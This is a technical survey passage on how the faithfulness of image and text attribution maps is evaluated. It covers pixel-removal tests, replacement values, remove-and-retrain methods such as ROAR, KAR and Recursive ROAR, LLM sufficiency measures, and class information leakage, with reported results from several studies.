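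Wang and Wang prefer LeRF to MoRF for this reason. Damage to the picture that lowers the classifier's confidence improves a ranking's score in a MoRF test but worsens it in a LeRF test. They searched for the best removal order under each rule on a photograph of a crane and drew the results as maps. As the patches shrank, the MoRF map became noisy first. The LeRF map resisted noise better, and the map for the difference between the two curves resisted it best. They recommend removing patches instead of pixels and reporting either LeRF or the difference. Experimenters should also state whether they recorded the class probability or the raw score that the network computes before it, because the best order differed between the two.

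### Control maps that score well

A test can give the same ranking with every replacement value and still be wrong, so Stassin and colleagues included three maps that ignore the model: a random map, the output of a Sobel edge filter, and a smooth blob in the middle of the picture. They expected a faithfulness measure to rank all three near the bottom, but none of the measures did so for every network and dataset they tried, which included VGG16 on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

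The edge filter and the central blob may deserve some credit, because both often pick out the object. That reason doesn't apply to the random map, yet both Pixel Flipping and Selectivity ranked it well on ResNet-50. Speckle may again be the cause for Pixel Flipping, since a random map scatters its top-ranked pixels more widely than any real method does. Speckle can't explain the result for Selectivity, which removes whole patches and was the most stable of the measures.

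Stassin and colleagues suggest using Pixel Flipping and Selectivity only to compare methods whose maps look alike, such as gradient methods with each other, because sparse, speckled maps usually score better than smooth ones. This advice is cautious, but it rules out many comparisons that people want to make.

### Reporting more than one replacement value

As a remedy, Stassin and colleagues recommend running the test with several replacement values. Papers from 2026 show what this adds. In the preprint *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) propose an attribution method for VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as sequences of patches in four directions. They tuned the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on another 1,000, scoring it by the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. A random ranking, which should ideally score zero, scored about 0.01.

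When the mean colour replaced the removed parts of the image, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller of two VMamba networks, against 3.88 for MambaLRP, an earlier method. On the larger network the scores were 3.81 and 3.72. Both differences were statistically significant. Kakati and Puhan then repeated the test on the same maps with blur as the replacement, and MambaLIFT no longer had a clear lead. On the smaller network they could conclude only that it was not worse than MambaLRP by more than 0.10, a margin they had set beforehand. On the larger network they could conclude only that the two methods were equivalent within that margin. They had also used mean-colour replacement to choose the settings of both methods, from fifteen combinations for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP, so part of MambaLIFT's original lead may reflect tuning to that replacement.

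The replacement value is separate from the baseline that a method such as Integrated Gradients uses to compute its map, and matching the two does not guarantee a good score. In the mean-colour test on the smaller network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 with the mean colour as its baseline and 2.54 with an average over four noise baselines.

Sometimes the order of the methods survives a change of replacement value and the size of the lead does not. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, present a method called Ra-NEM and report the insertion score minus the deletion score for three replacement values on the network ConvNeXt:

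| Replacement value | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM leads in every row, but its advantage over RISE is 0.199 with zeros and only 0.063 with blur.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages its main results over three replacements (black, the mean colour and blur) and gives the separate figures in a supplement. Averaging makes it harder to outscore other methods by choosing a convenient replacement, but it also hides any disagreement between the three, which readers need to see to judge how far the result depends on the manner of removal.

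### Training maps to win the test

Researchers who judge maps by their insertion and deletion scores can also build maps to optimise those scores. Møller and colleagues argue that if the areas under the insertion and deletion curves measure a quality people want in a map, optimising them directly is more principled than using a rule of thumb and hoping it scores well.

For Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce the map while the classifier stays fixed. At each training step they draw a random number k, keep the k pixels that the current map ranks highest, and fill the rest with zeros, blur or noise. They then adjust the second network to keep the classifier's probability for its original class high. After training, Ra-NEM produces a map in about 0.004 seconds, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE. Across four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion minus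 deletion and RISE averaged 0.422. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes picks the wrong area because, unlike most of the other methods, it predicts a map without testing it on the photograph.

They also prove that, under monotonicity, the order with the best area gives the best set of features at every size. Monotonicity means that the best pair of features contains the best single feature, the best three contain the best pair, and so on. Duplicated evidence breaks this condition. In the earlier example, where patches A and B show the same evidence, removing C does the most damage of any single patch, but removing A and B does the most damage of any pair. Møller and colleagues admit that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who draws a single map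 of relative importance already assumes it.

Schinagl and colleagues take a similar approach with a method called AHA, but they worry more that a network trained to rank individual pixels could raise its scores with fine patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. To prevent this, they rank square regions instead of pixels, randomly vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. On a vision transformer, with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. Three further optimisation steps on each test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649, the best in the comparison.

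AHA was less dominant on a measure it was not trained for. When the experimenters used each map to dim the background, the classifier's output fell by an average of 12.5% with the refined AHA maps and 11.2% with maps from TIS, an older method. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

Wang and Wang raise a more general objection: every score has some ranking that maximises it, but that ranking may not be the explanation anyone wanted. They still defend TRACE as an explanation in its own right, because it has a clear meaning: removing the highlighted area will change the prediction. That is true of the altered picture, but the classifier may treat that picture differently from the original.

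### High scores by another route

Zhang and McMillan tested this by building maps to maximise the insertion score and then looking inside the classifier. For each photograph, their procedure, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), uses five nested masks that replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture. It adjusts the masks step by step to raise the classifier's score for its original prediction, then averages them to produce the map.

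EQO got the highest insertion scores in the study by a wide margin, but its maps broke up into scattered fragments. When Zhang and McMillan ran it on an all-black picture with a particular class as the target, a ResNet-50 predicted that class 97.1% of the time. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the masking must have created the patterns that the classifier responded to.

Their second check concerned channels, the internal feature detectors of a convolutional network. On the untouched photograph, they switched off the channels in a late layer one after another, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the class had fallen below half its original value. They then ran the insertion test again with those channels off and computed

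ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on

If the inserted pixels work through the same features as the original photograph, ρ should be low. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet include two versions of EQO with a constraint called ClipGrad:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ (lower is better) | Black pictures that gave the requested class |
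|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | not tested |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

EQO kept 82% of its insertion score without the channels that had supported the original prediction, while Grad-CAM kept 43%. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the scores for any method, so the number of missing channels did not cause the drops. In what Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting, the altered pictures lead the model to the right class through different internal features.

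ClipGrad prevents most of it. While EQO adjusts the masks, ClipGrad's strict version discards any change that would move a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph. The looser version only stops EQO from activating units that were inactive on that photograph. EQO lost much of its insertion score with either version but still beat all eleven existing methods on ResNet-50.

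EQO is an extreme case, since it optimises insertion alone and works close to pixel level. It also had the worst deletion score in the table, so an experimenter who reported both scores would have had some warning. Ra-NEM trains with several replacement values and AHA with whole regions, which should make this kind of exploit harder. But the extra tests that Møller and colleagues and Schinagl and colleagues describe do not examine the classifier's hidden activations, so they might not detect rerouting. An insertion or deletion score is weak evidence for a map trained on that score.

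The internal checks have limits too. Every step of an insertion test changes the hidden activations somewhat, and Zhang and McMillan give no value of ρ above which a map counts as unfaithful. When they masked image patches instead of channels on a vision transformer, the check did not single out EQO, which kept 45% of its score while two ordinary methods kept 46% and 47%. The black-picture test still detected EQO, with a rate of 99.5%.

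### Controlling how much text remains

Language models raise a different problem because one attribution map may lead to more text being removed than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) studies models such as Llama and Mistral, which write their output one token at a time. A prompt with words cut out may be unlike anything in the training data. Two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, are meant to reduce this problem by removing words at random, with probabilities taken from the map. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. If the word is removed, its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, is set to zero.

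Let Δ be the distance between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, where 0 means that they are identical. Let Δ₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Then:

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ(high-scoring words mostly kept)) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ(high-scoring words mostly removed) / Δ₀

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures necessity, and higher is better for both. Huang and Chan noticed that both depend on the average size of a map's scores. Suppose one map gives the four words of a prompt 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them half those scores. The Soft-NS test keeps 1.6 words on average with the first map and only 0.8 with the second. The first map will probably get a better result because the model receives more of the prompt, although both maps give the words the same relative importance.

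To correct this, Huang and Chan choose a target π for the average share of words to keep. They raise each map's scores to a power α, chosen for that map so that the mean of the new scores equals π. They repeat the test for values of π from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve. For the second map in the example, a target of 0.4 requires an α of about 0.54, which turns its scores into roughly 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. Both maps now keep 1.6 words on average.

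The correction doesn't make the two maps equal. At the same target, the first map still has 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so it concentrates more on the first word and can get a different result. The corrected measures therefore depend on how well the scores work as probabilities as well as on whether they put the words in the right order. They also still replace words with an embedding of zeros, which a language model doesn't normally receive in training.

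Huang and Chan used the corrected measures to compare attribution methods on classification and open-ended writing tasks. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on necessity, but no method dominated on sufficiency. They also distinguish two ways of running the test. Ordinarily, the model recomputes its attention after the experimenter removes words, so other words that received little attention in the full prompt can receive more. Alternatively, the experimenter fixes the attention weights at their values for the full prompt. Attention then can't shift to the remaining words, so any change in the output comes mainly from losing the content that the missing words carried.

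## Retraining a network on what is left after removal

A better choice of replacement value makes removal less disruptive, but the model still receives inputs it never learned to handle. Hooker and colleagues instead damaged the training pictures in the same way as the test pictures and trained a new network on the damaged pictures. This network sees grey pixels in every training picture, so it can learn to ignore them. If it is still less accurate than a network trained on whole pictures, removal probably took away information it needed.

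### ROAR and KAR step by step

To score one attribution method with ROAR (Remove And Retrain), the experimenter does the following:

1. Train a network on the original pictures and compute a map for every picture in both the training set and the test set.
2. Rank the pixels of each picture from the highest score to the lowest.
3. In both sets, replace the top t% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. Hooker and colleagues used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 for t.
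4. Train a network of the same design on the altered training set, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat step 4 five times and average the results, because training runs differ slightly.
6. Do the same with the control rankings, one random and one from an edge filter.

A good ranking lowers accuracy more than a random ranking does. ROAR produces one accuracy for a whole set of images, so it can evaluate an attribution method but not an individual map.

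KAR (Keep And Retrain) does the reverse of ROAR. It keeps the top t% of pixels and replaces the rest, so a good ranking keeps accuracy high. ROAR therefore tests whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary and KAR tests whether they are sufficient, both using a new network instead of the trained one.

### A trial with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features carried the answer. Each example has 16 features x and a label y:

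x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

The number z determines the label. The list a is the same for every example and is nonzero only in its first four places, so only the first four features depend on z. All 16 features contain the noise η, in amounts set by the list d, and ε is a weaker noise. The model is linear and fitted by least squares.

They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that do not depend on z. The fixed model's accuracy fell early, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 features, or 75% of the total, were gone, and dropped only when informative features were removed.

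The formula suggests that the fixed model did worse without the features that contain nothing about z because it used them to cancel noise in the other features. A simple example has three features, x₁ = 2z + n, x₂ = z + n and x₃ = n, where n is shared noise. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model uses x₁ − x₃, because the shared noise cancels and leaves 2z. Setting x₃ to zero changes the output to 2z + n, which will often have the wrong sign when n is large. A model retrained without x₃ can use x₁ − x₂ instead, which equals z.

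Hooker and colleagues treat the early drop in the fixed model's accuracy as a false alarm. They are right about the data, since the label can be recovered without x₃. But the original model did depend on x₃, so a faithful map of that model would give x₃ a high score. Under ROAR, this would count against the map, as it would for a faithful map of the classifier that relied on snow.

### The large experiment

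For the main experiment, Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (species of birds) and Food 101 (dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, each at five levels of t and with pixels either removed or kept. This made 180 altered versions of each collection, or 540 in all.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures cut the fixed network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%. The fixed network therefore lost most of its accuracy because it had not been trained on such pictures, and a random tenth of the pixels held most of the information needed for the task.

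The table shows the accuracy (in %) of networks retrained without the 90% of pixels that each ranking placed highest. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
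| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. At lower levels of removal they did no better than random, except that Guided Backpropagation had a small lead when only 10% of the pixels were removed (58.47% accuracy on Birdsnap against 60.11% for random, where lower is better). Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly when any of them chose the pixels.

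SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad-Squared, but takes the variance of the scores from the 15 noisy copies instead of the average of their squares. The variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, so the two methods give nearly the same result when a pixel's positive and negative scores cancel out, as they did in many of the pictures. Ordinary SmoothGrad was among the worst. On Birdsnap, networks trained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest reached 65.02% accuracy, less than two points below the result for whole pictures.

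### Pixels with negative scores

Ordinary SmoothGrad did much worse than the random ranking, which a poor method might be expected to match. This means that the pixels SmoothGrad ranked lowest were unusually informative.

The sign of the scores probably explains part of this. The basic methods give negative scores to pixels that lower the output, and ROAR ranks these last for removal. After 90% removal, the remaining pixels are those with the most negative scores, and many of them may lie on the object. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) criticizes ROAR because negative features that overlap the object stay in the picture and give the new network information about it. A map could therefore get a worse ROAR result for correctly identifying which pixels count against a class.

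Hooker and colleagues tested squaring the scores without averaging over noisy copies. Squaring removes the sign, so the ranking depends only on the size of each score. All three basic methods improved and did slightly better than random, which suggests that the size of a score indicates importance more reliably than its sign. But the gain was small compared with that of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and the researchers could not fully explain the additional improvement. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered over the picture.

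### Why KAR separates methods poorly

The attribution methods' results were much closer together under KAR. Hooker and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find pixels worth keeping than to find the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most.

On ImageNet, KAR leaves little room for a ranking to beat a random one. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives 63.60% accuracy and whole pictures give 76.68%, so even a perfect ranking could gain only about 13 points. Under ROAR, a random ranking gives almost the same accuracy as under KAR, but a better ranking could lower it nearly to zero. Many different sets of pixels in a photograph are almost sufficient for the task, at least for a network trained on them, so finding one is weak evidence that a map is good.

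The ranking of the methods also changed. Networks trained on the top tenth of pixels from VarGrad on gradients, the best method in the ImageNet column above, reached only 53.38% accuracy, ten points below random. SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients was slightly below random, and Guided Backpropagation, the worst of the three basic methods under ROAR, reached 71.03%. Scattered pixels may have an advantage because they sample the whole image, while a compact group shows only one part of the object.

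Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combine the two tests in a measure called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% kept − accuracy with only the bottom k% kept

Both accuracies come from retrained networks. A random ranking should score zero, and a negative score means that the pixels ranked lowest are more useful than those ranked highest. Hooker and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation for ImageNet at k = 10, because removing the top 90% leaves the bottom 10%:

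| Ranking | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 | 0.07 |
| Input gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 2.18 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 | 52.16 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 | 42.97 |

Seen this way, the basic methods are no longer worse than random. The top and bottom tenths of their rankings are both more informative than a random tenth of the pixels, as they would be if large scores of either sign marked useful pixels. The effect is stronger on Birdsnap, where a random tenth of the pixels gives 37.24% accuracy, the top tenth from Integrated Gradients gives 62.64%, and the bottom tenth gives 60.30%. The ROAR score alone does not distinguish a method that finds useful pixels but ranks half of them at the wrong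 end from one that finds none.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, so its sign did not affect their results. The results depended heavily on the model. DiffROAR was positive for a simple network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%. When they trained the same kinds of network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the input, gradients scored well on all the collections they tried. A finding that gradients are no better than random therefore partly reflects the networks tested.

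### What it means when accuracy falls, or does not

According to Hooker and colleagues, if accuracy drops after removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model, and the ranking is good. If accuracy doesn't drop, the features may have been of no use to the model, in which case the ranking was poor, or the same information may be present elsewhere in the input.

The first reading assumes that the old and new networks solve the task in similar ways. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one the maps describe. They argue that if removing the method's chosen pixels lowers accuracy far more than removing random ones, the method has found something that matters. Such a result does show that the pixels matter for the task, but it is still an assumption that the first network used them. That assumption is reasonable when both networks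 have the same design and learned from the same photographs.

Redundancy is the harder problem. A retrained network can use a single remaining copy of duplicated evidence, so accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop, which would show that the last copy was gone. The drop is easy to see in the artificial data, but it may be spread over the whole curve in photographs, where copies are partial and their locations vary from one picture to the next.

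*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example how redundancy hides differences between maps. Suppose two pictures, one per class, differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. A new classifier can separate them as long as either of the first two pixels remains. One map gives the pixels scores of 1, 2 and 0, in proportion to the differences, and another gives 2, 1 and 0. With either map, accuracy falls only once both of the first two pixels are removed, so ROAR rates the maps equal, although only the first map ranks the pixels correctly.

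They also object that the result depends on using pixels as units. If the same two pictures were described in coordinates where their entire difference lay along one axis, a single removal would erase it. Their alternative, GOAR, subtracts the map from the picture instead of deleting pixels, so all the highlighted features fade together. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, then makes the result look natural before retraining. This avoids all-or-nothing removal, but the outcome also depends on what the generator puts back.

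### Recomputing the map after each removal

For some models, Hooker and colleagues recommended dealing with redundancy in another way, by computing new maps after each retraining. ROAR is not valid for those models without this step. A decision rule such as "A or D" may use only A, and a faithful map will then assign D no importance. Once A is removed, the retrained rule will use D and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map appears worthless. They thought new maps were unnecessary for deep networks, and their experiment was too large to compute them.

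Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, recomputed the attribution map after each retraining of a text classifier, a procedure they called Recursive ROAR. For example, a film review may call the film "great" and add that the writer "liked" it, and the map may put all its weight on "great". ROAR replaces that word with a neutral marker, and the retrained model gets the answer from "liked", which ordinary ROAR would remove only much later because its score was low. Recursive ROAR instead computes a new map from the retrained model. If the attribution method is faithful, "liked" should now score highest and be masked next. Masked words stay masked, and the cycle of mapping, masking and retraining continues in steps of 10% of the text.

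Madsen and colleagues repeated the trial with sixteen features, but ranked them by the weights of the fitted linear model. Hooker and colleagues had used fixed orders, so their trial did not test a map that overlooks duplicates. In the repeated trial, ordinary ROAR fell short of the ideal curve, while Recursive ROAR matched it exactly.

To compare results across tasks, Madsen and colleagues reduce each curve to one number, RACU:

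RACU = area between the random curve and the map's curve / area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked

Suppose accuracy is 90% on complete texts and 50% when every word is masked. With half the words masked, it is 80% for a random ranking and 60% for the map. If straight lines join the points, the area between the random and map curves is 10, and the area between the random curve and the 50% level is 25, so RACU is 40%. A map that does worse than random gets a negative value. Dividing by the second area is useful because some tasks remain partly solvable without the masked text. On SNLI, where the model must judge how two sentences relate, RoBERTa still scored 71% with every word of one sentence masked, because it could often infer the answer from the other sentence.

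The experiments used eight datasets and two models. One model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, and the other was RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. The table gives RACU in per cent for two attribution methods on four of the datasets. IMDB consists of film reviews, Diabetes of hospital records, and bAbI-3 of short artificial stories with questions.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
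|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 57.9 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was worse than random with one model and the best method with the other. Some of the figures are uncertain (the interval around −27.9 runs from about −77 to −10), but the finding that no method is best in every case doesn't depend on any one of them. Attention weights, which several earlier studies had dismissed as explanations, gave some of the best rankings for the LSTM on most of the datasets.

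Recomputing the maps makes a difference on the Diabetes records because they are long and repetitive. Under ordinary ROAR, gradient maps could not be distinguished from random ones, and it was unclear whether the maps were bad or the records redundant. When the maps were recomputed at each step, using gradients to choose what to remove lowered performance well below the random curve for both models.

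Removing 10% of the input at a time can still leave duplicates behind, because a faithful map may not highlight a second copy until the next round. When Madsen and colleagues removed one word at a time, performance sometimes fell sooner. RoBERTa scored about 30% on bAbI-3 after they removed ten words chosen by gradients, compared with 65% after a single step of 10%, or roughly 30 words. Removing words singly was practical only for the first ten.

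The remedy changes what the test measures. After the first round, the maps describe the retrained models, so the final curve measures how well an attribution method performs across a series of networks and shows little about any one of them. Madsen and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that the test assesses a model's architecture and not a specific trained instance. Someone checking the map of a classifier already in use in a hospital would learn only whether the method tends to work for classifiers of that type.

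### The cost of retraining

Hooker and colleagues, who worked at Google, trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. Few other groups could repeat the experiment, and most of those who use ROAR have scaled it down.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, or 120 training runs per dataset. They considered this too many for ImageNet, so they trained a small ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients again did poorly. Grad-CAM did much better, as did the paper's proposed methods, which remove unimportant neurons from the network before computing a gradient.

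Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, timed ROAR on a single graphics card. Scoring one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for their own test, which skips retraining. To confirm their findings on the larger images of Food 101, they had to train more than 1,000 networks.

Recursive ROAR takes more computing time than the ordinary version. In ordinary ROAR, the experimenter computes each map once and can train the networks for all five levels at the same time. In the recursive version, each level has to wait for the one before it and needs a new map for every training text, so the speed of the attribution method also matters. Integrated Gradients needs about 50 gradients for each map and accounted for roughly two-thirds of the computing time that Madsen and colleagues used. They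 considered the test feasible for RoBERTa, which needs only a short round of further training, but difficult for large language models such as T5, which is far smaller than the models people most want to explain today.

The compute needed for retraining also limits the evidence. Results on small pictures and small networks may not predict how a method behaves on large ones, and three or five runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. In a 2026 review, Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR and KAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because they control for distribution shift, but note that researchers have applied them only at small scale.

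### A ranking that later work disputes

Hooker and colleagues' results were influential because they were so clear: popular methods lost to a random ranking, and two little-known variants won by 50 points. Later experiments have not upheld that order. Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with its SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions on CIFAR-10, retraining each time and removing up to half the pixels. These are the orders they found, from best to worst:

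| Replacement value | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | plain, VarGrad, Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, Squared, VarGrad |
| Estimate from neighbouring pixels | SmoothGrad, plain, Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, Squared, VarGrad |

When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, SmoothGrad was worst in one direction of removal and best in the other. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two directions was −0.01, so a method's rank in one did not predict its rank in the other. When the replacement values were estimated from neighbouring pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61. Plain Integrated Gradients beat both the squared and the VarGrad versions in all four comparisons, the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found. The study used smaller pictures and a smaller network than theirs, so it is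 not an exact repetition. Still, a ranking that depends on the image collection, the replacement value and the direction of removal can't serve as a general guide to choosing a method.

Rong and colleagues blame the disagreement mainly on the outline of the removed area, because a retrained network can learn the class from it. The results of Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the smoothness of the map also matters, since smooth maps cover whole features while grainy ones leave pieces visible.

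ROAR is still used to support new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after removing the half of the pixels that its method ranked highest, well below the accuracy for any competing method. The paper calls ROAR more rigorous than tests on a fixed model, which is true with respect to distribution shift. But the paper's lead was measured on one dataset of small images, and rankings of this kind changed when Rong and colleagues changed the value used to replace removed pixels.

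## What retrained accuracy measures besides the quality of the map

A ROAR test evaluates a map of the original network by the accuracy of a new network, which can learn from any information left in the altered images. The test therefore measures information in the data, and its result reflects the quality of the map only if both networks use that information in much the same way. Even then, the accuracy also depends on the outline of the removed area and the smoothness of the map.

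### True to the model or true to the data

Attribution methods face a similar choice between the model and the data. The Shapley value adds features one at a time, so it needs a rule for the model's output when some of them are missing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two such rules. For a model f and a set S of features with known values x_S, they are:

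interventional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional and observational rules both average the model's output over possible values of the missing features. The interventional rule draws those values without regard to the known features, while the observational rule draws values that tend to occur with them. If we know a person has a large waist but their weight is missing, the interventional rule uses the weights of everyone in the data, and the observational rule uses the weights of people with large waists.

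The difference matters most for features the model ignores. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They divided the credit for its predictions among those four features and a fifth, body mass index, which the model never received. The interventional Shapley value gave body mass index zero credit, while the observational value gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues call the interventional result true to the model and the observational result true to the data.

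Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of attribution method depends on the purpose. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change, and only features that the bank's model uses can change its decision. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a lending site, and set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

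A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any one model. To study this case, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They used a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking spreads credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Even so, Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the better choice for most applications of explainable AI.

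Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional rule for almost all uses, whereas Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional (observational) rule for risk management, because intervening on one feature at a time creates combinations that never occur in the data. Tests of attribution maps involve much the same trade-off. A removal test on the fixed network examines the network being explained but uses unrealistic pictures, which ROAR avoids by retraining, though it then measures what the data allow another network to learn.

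If the mortality model had received all five features but learned to ignore body mass index, a version retrained without waist circumference could use body mass index instead, and its accuracy might hardly fall. The rule "A or D" has the same problem. For algorithms that explicitly select features, such as the Lasso, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the inputs that the model ignores before retraining, so that the new model can't use them either.

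For deep networks, the argument relies on the old and new networks being similar. The supporting example is an input containing information the model cannot use, such as a feature with a curved relationship to the output when the model is linear. A retrained linear model can't use it either, so removing it leaves accuracy unchanged, as it should. This is a good reason to keep the same design when retraining, but the example doesn't cover information that the original network could have learned to use but didn't.

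### How the removed area reveals the class

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right side of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and the experimenter replaces the highlighted pixels with grey. The object is gone, but a retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays near 100%, so the map gets the worst possible ROAR result. Rong and colleagues, who give this example, call the effect class information leakage.

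Their analysis uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let x′ be the altered picture and C its class. More information about C in x′ generally means higher accuracy after retraining, but the relationship is not exact. With two equally common classes, there is one bit of uncertainty about C. If x′ contains half a bit of information about C, the best possible classifier is between 75% and 89% accurate.

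Let M be the mask, the pattern that shows which pixels are gone. There are two ways to add up the information that x′ and M together provide about C, depending on which comes first:

I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(C; M | x′) is what M adds for someone who has already seen x′. Moving that term to the other side gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

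I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information that determines the ROAR result. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the feature information, which is what someone who already knows the mask can learn about the class from the remaining pixels. Rong and colleagues argue that a test should measure only this term. I(C; M) is the mask information, which is what someone can learn about the class from the mask alone. They call I(C; M | x′) the mitigator because it offsets the mask information. If the mask is visible in the altered picture, it adds no information beyond the picture itself, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

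In the left-or-right example, the values in bits are:

| Replacement | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
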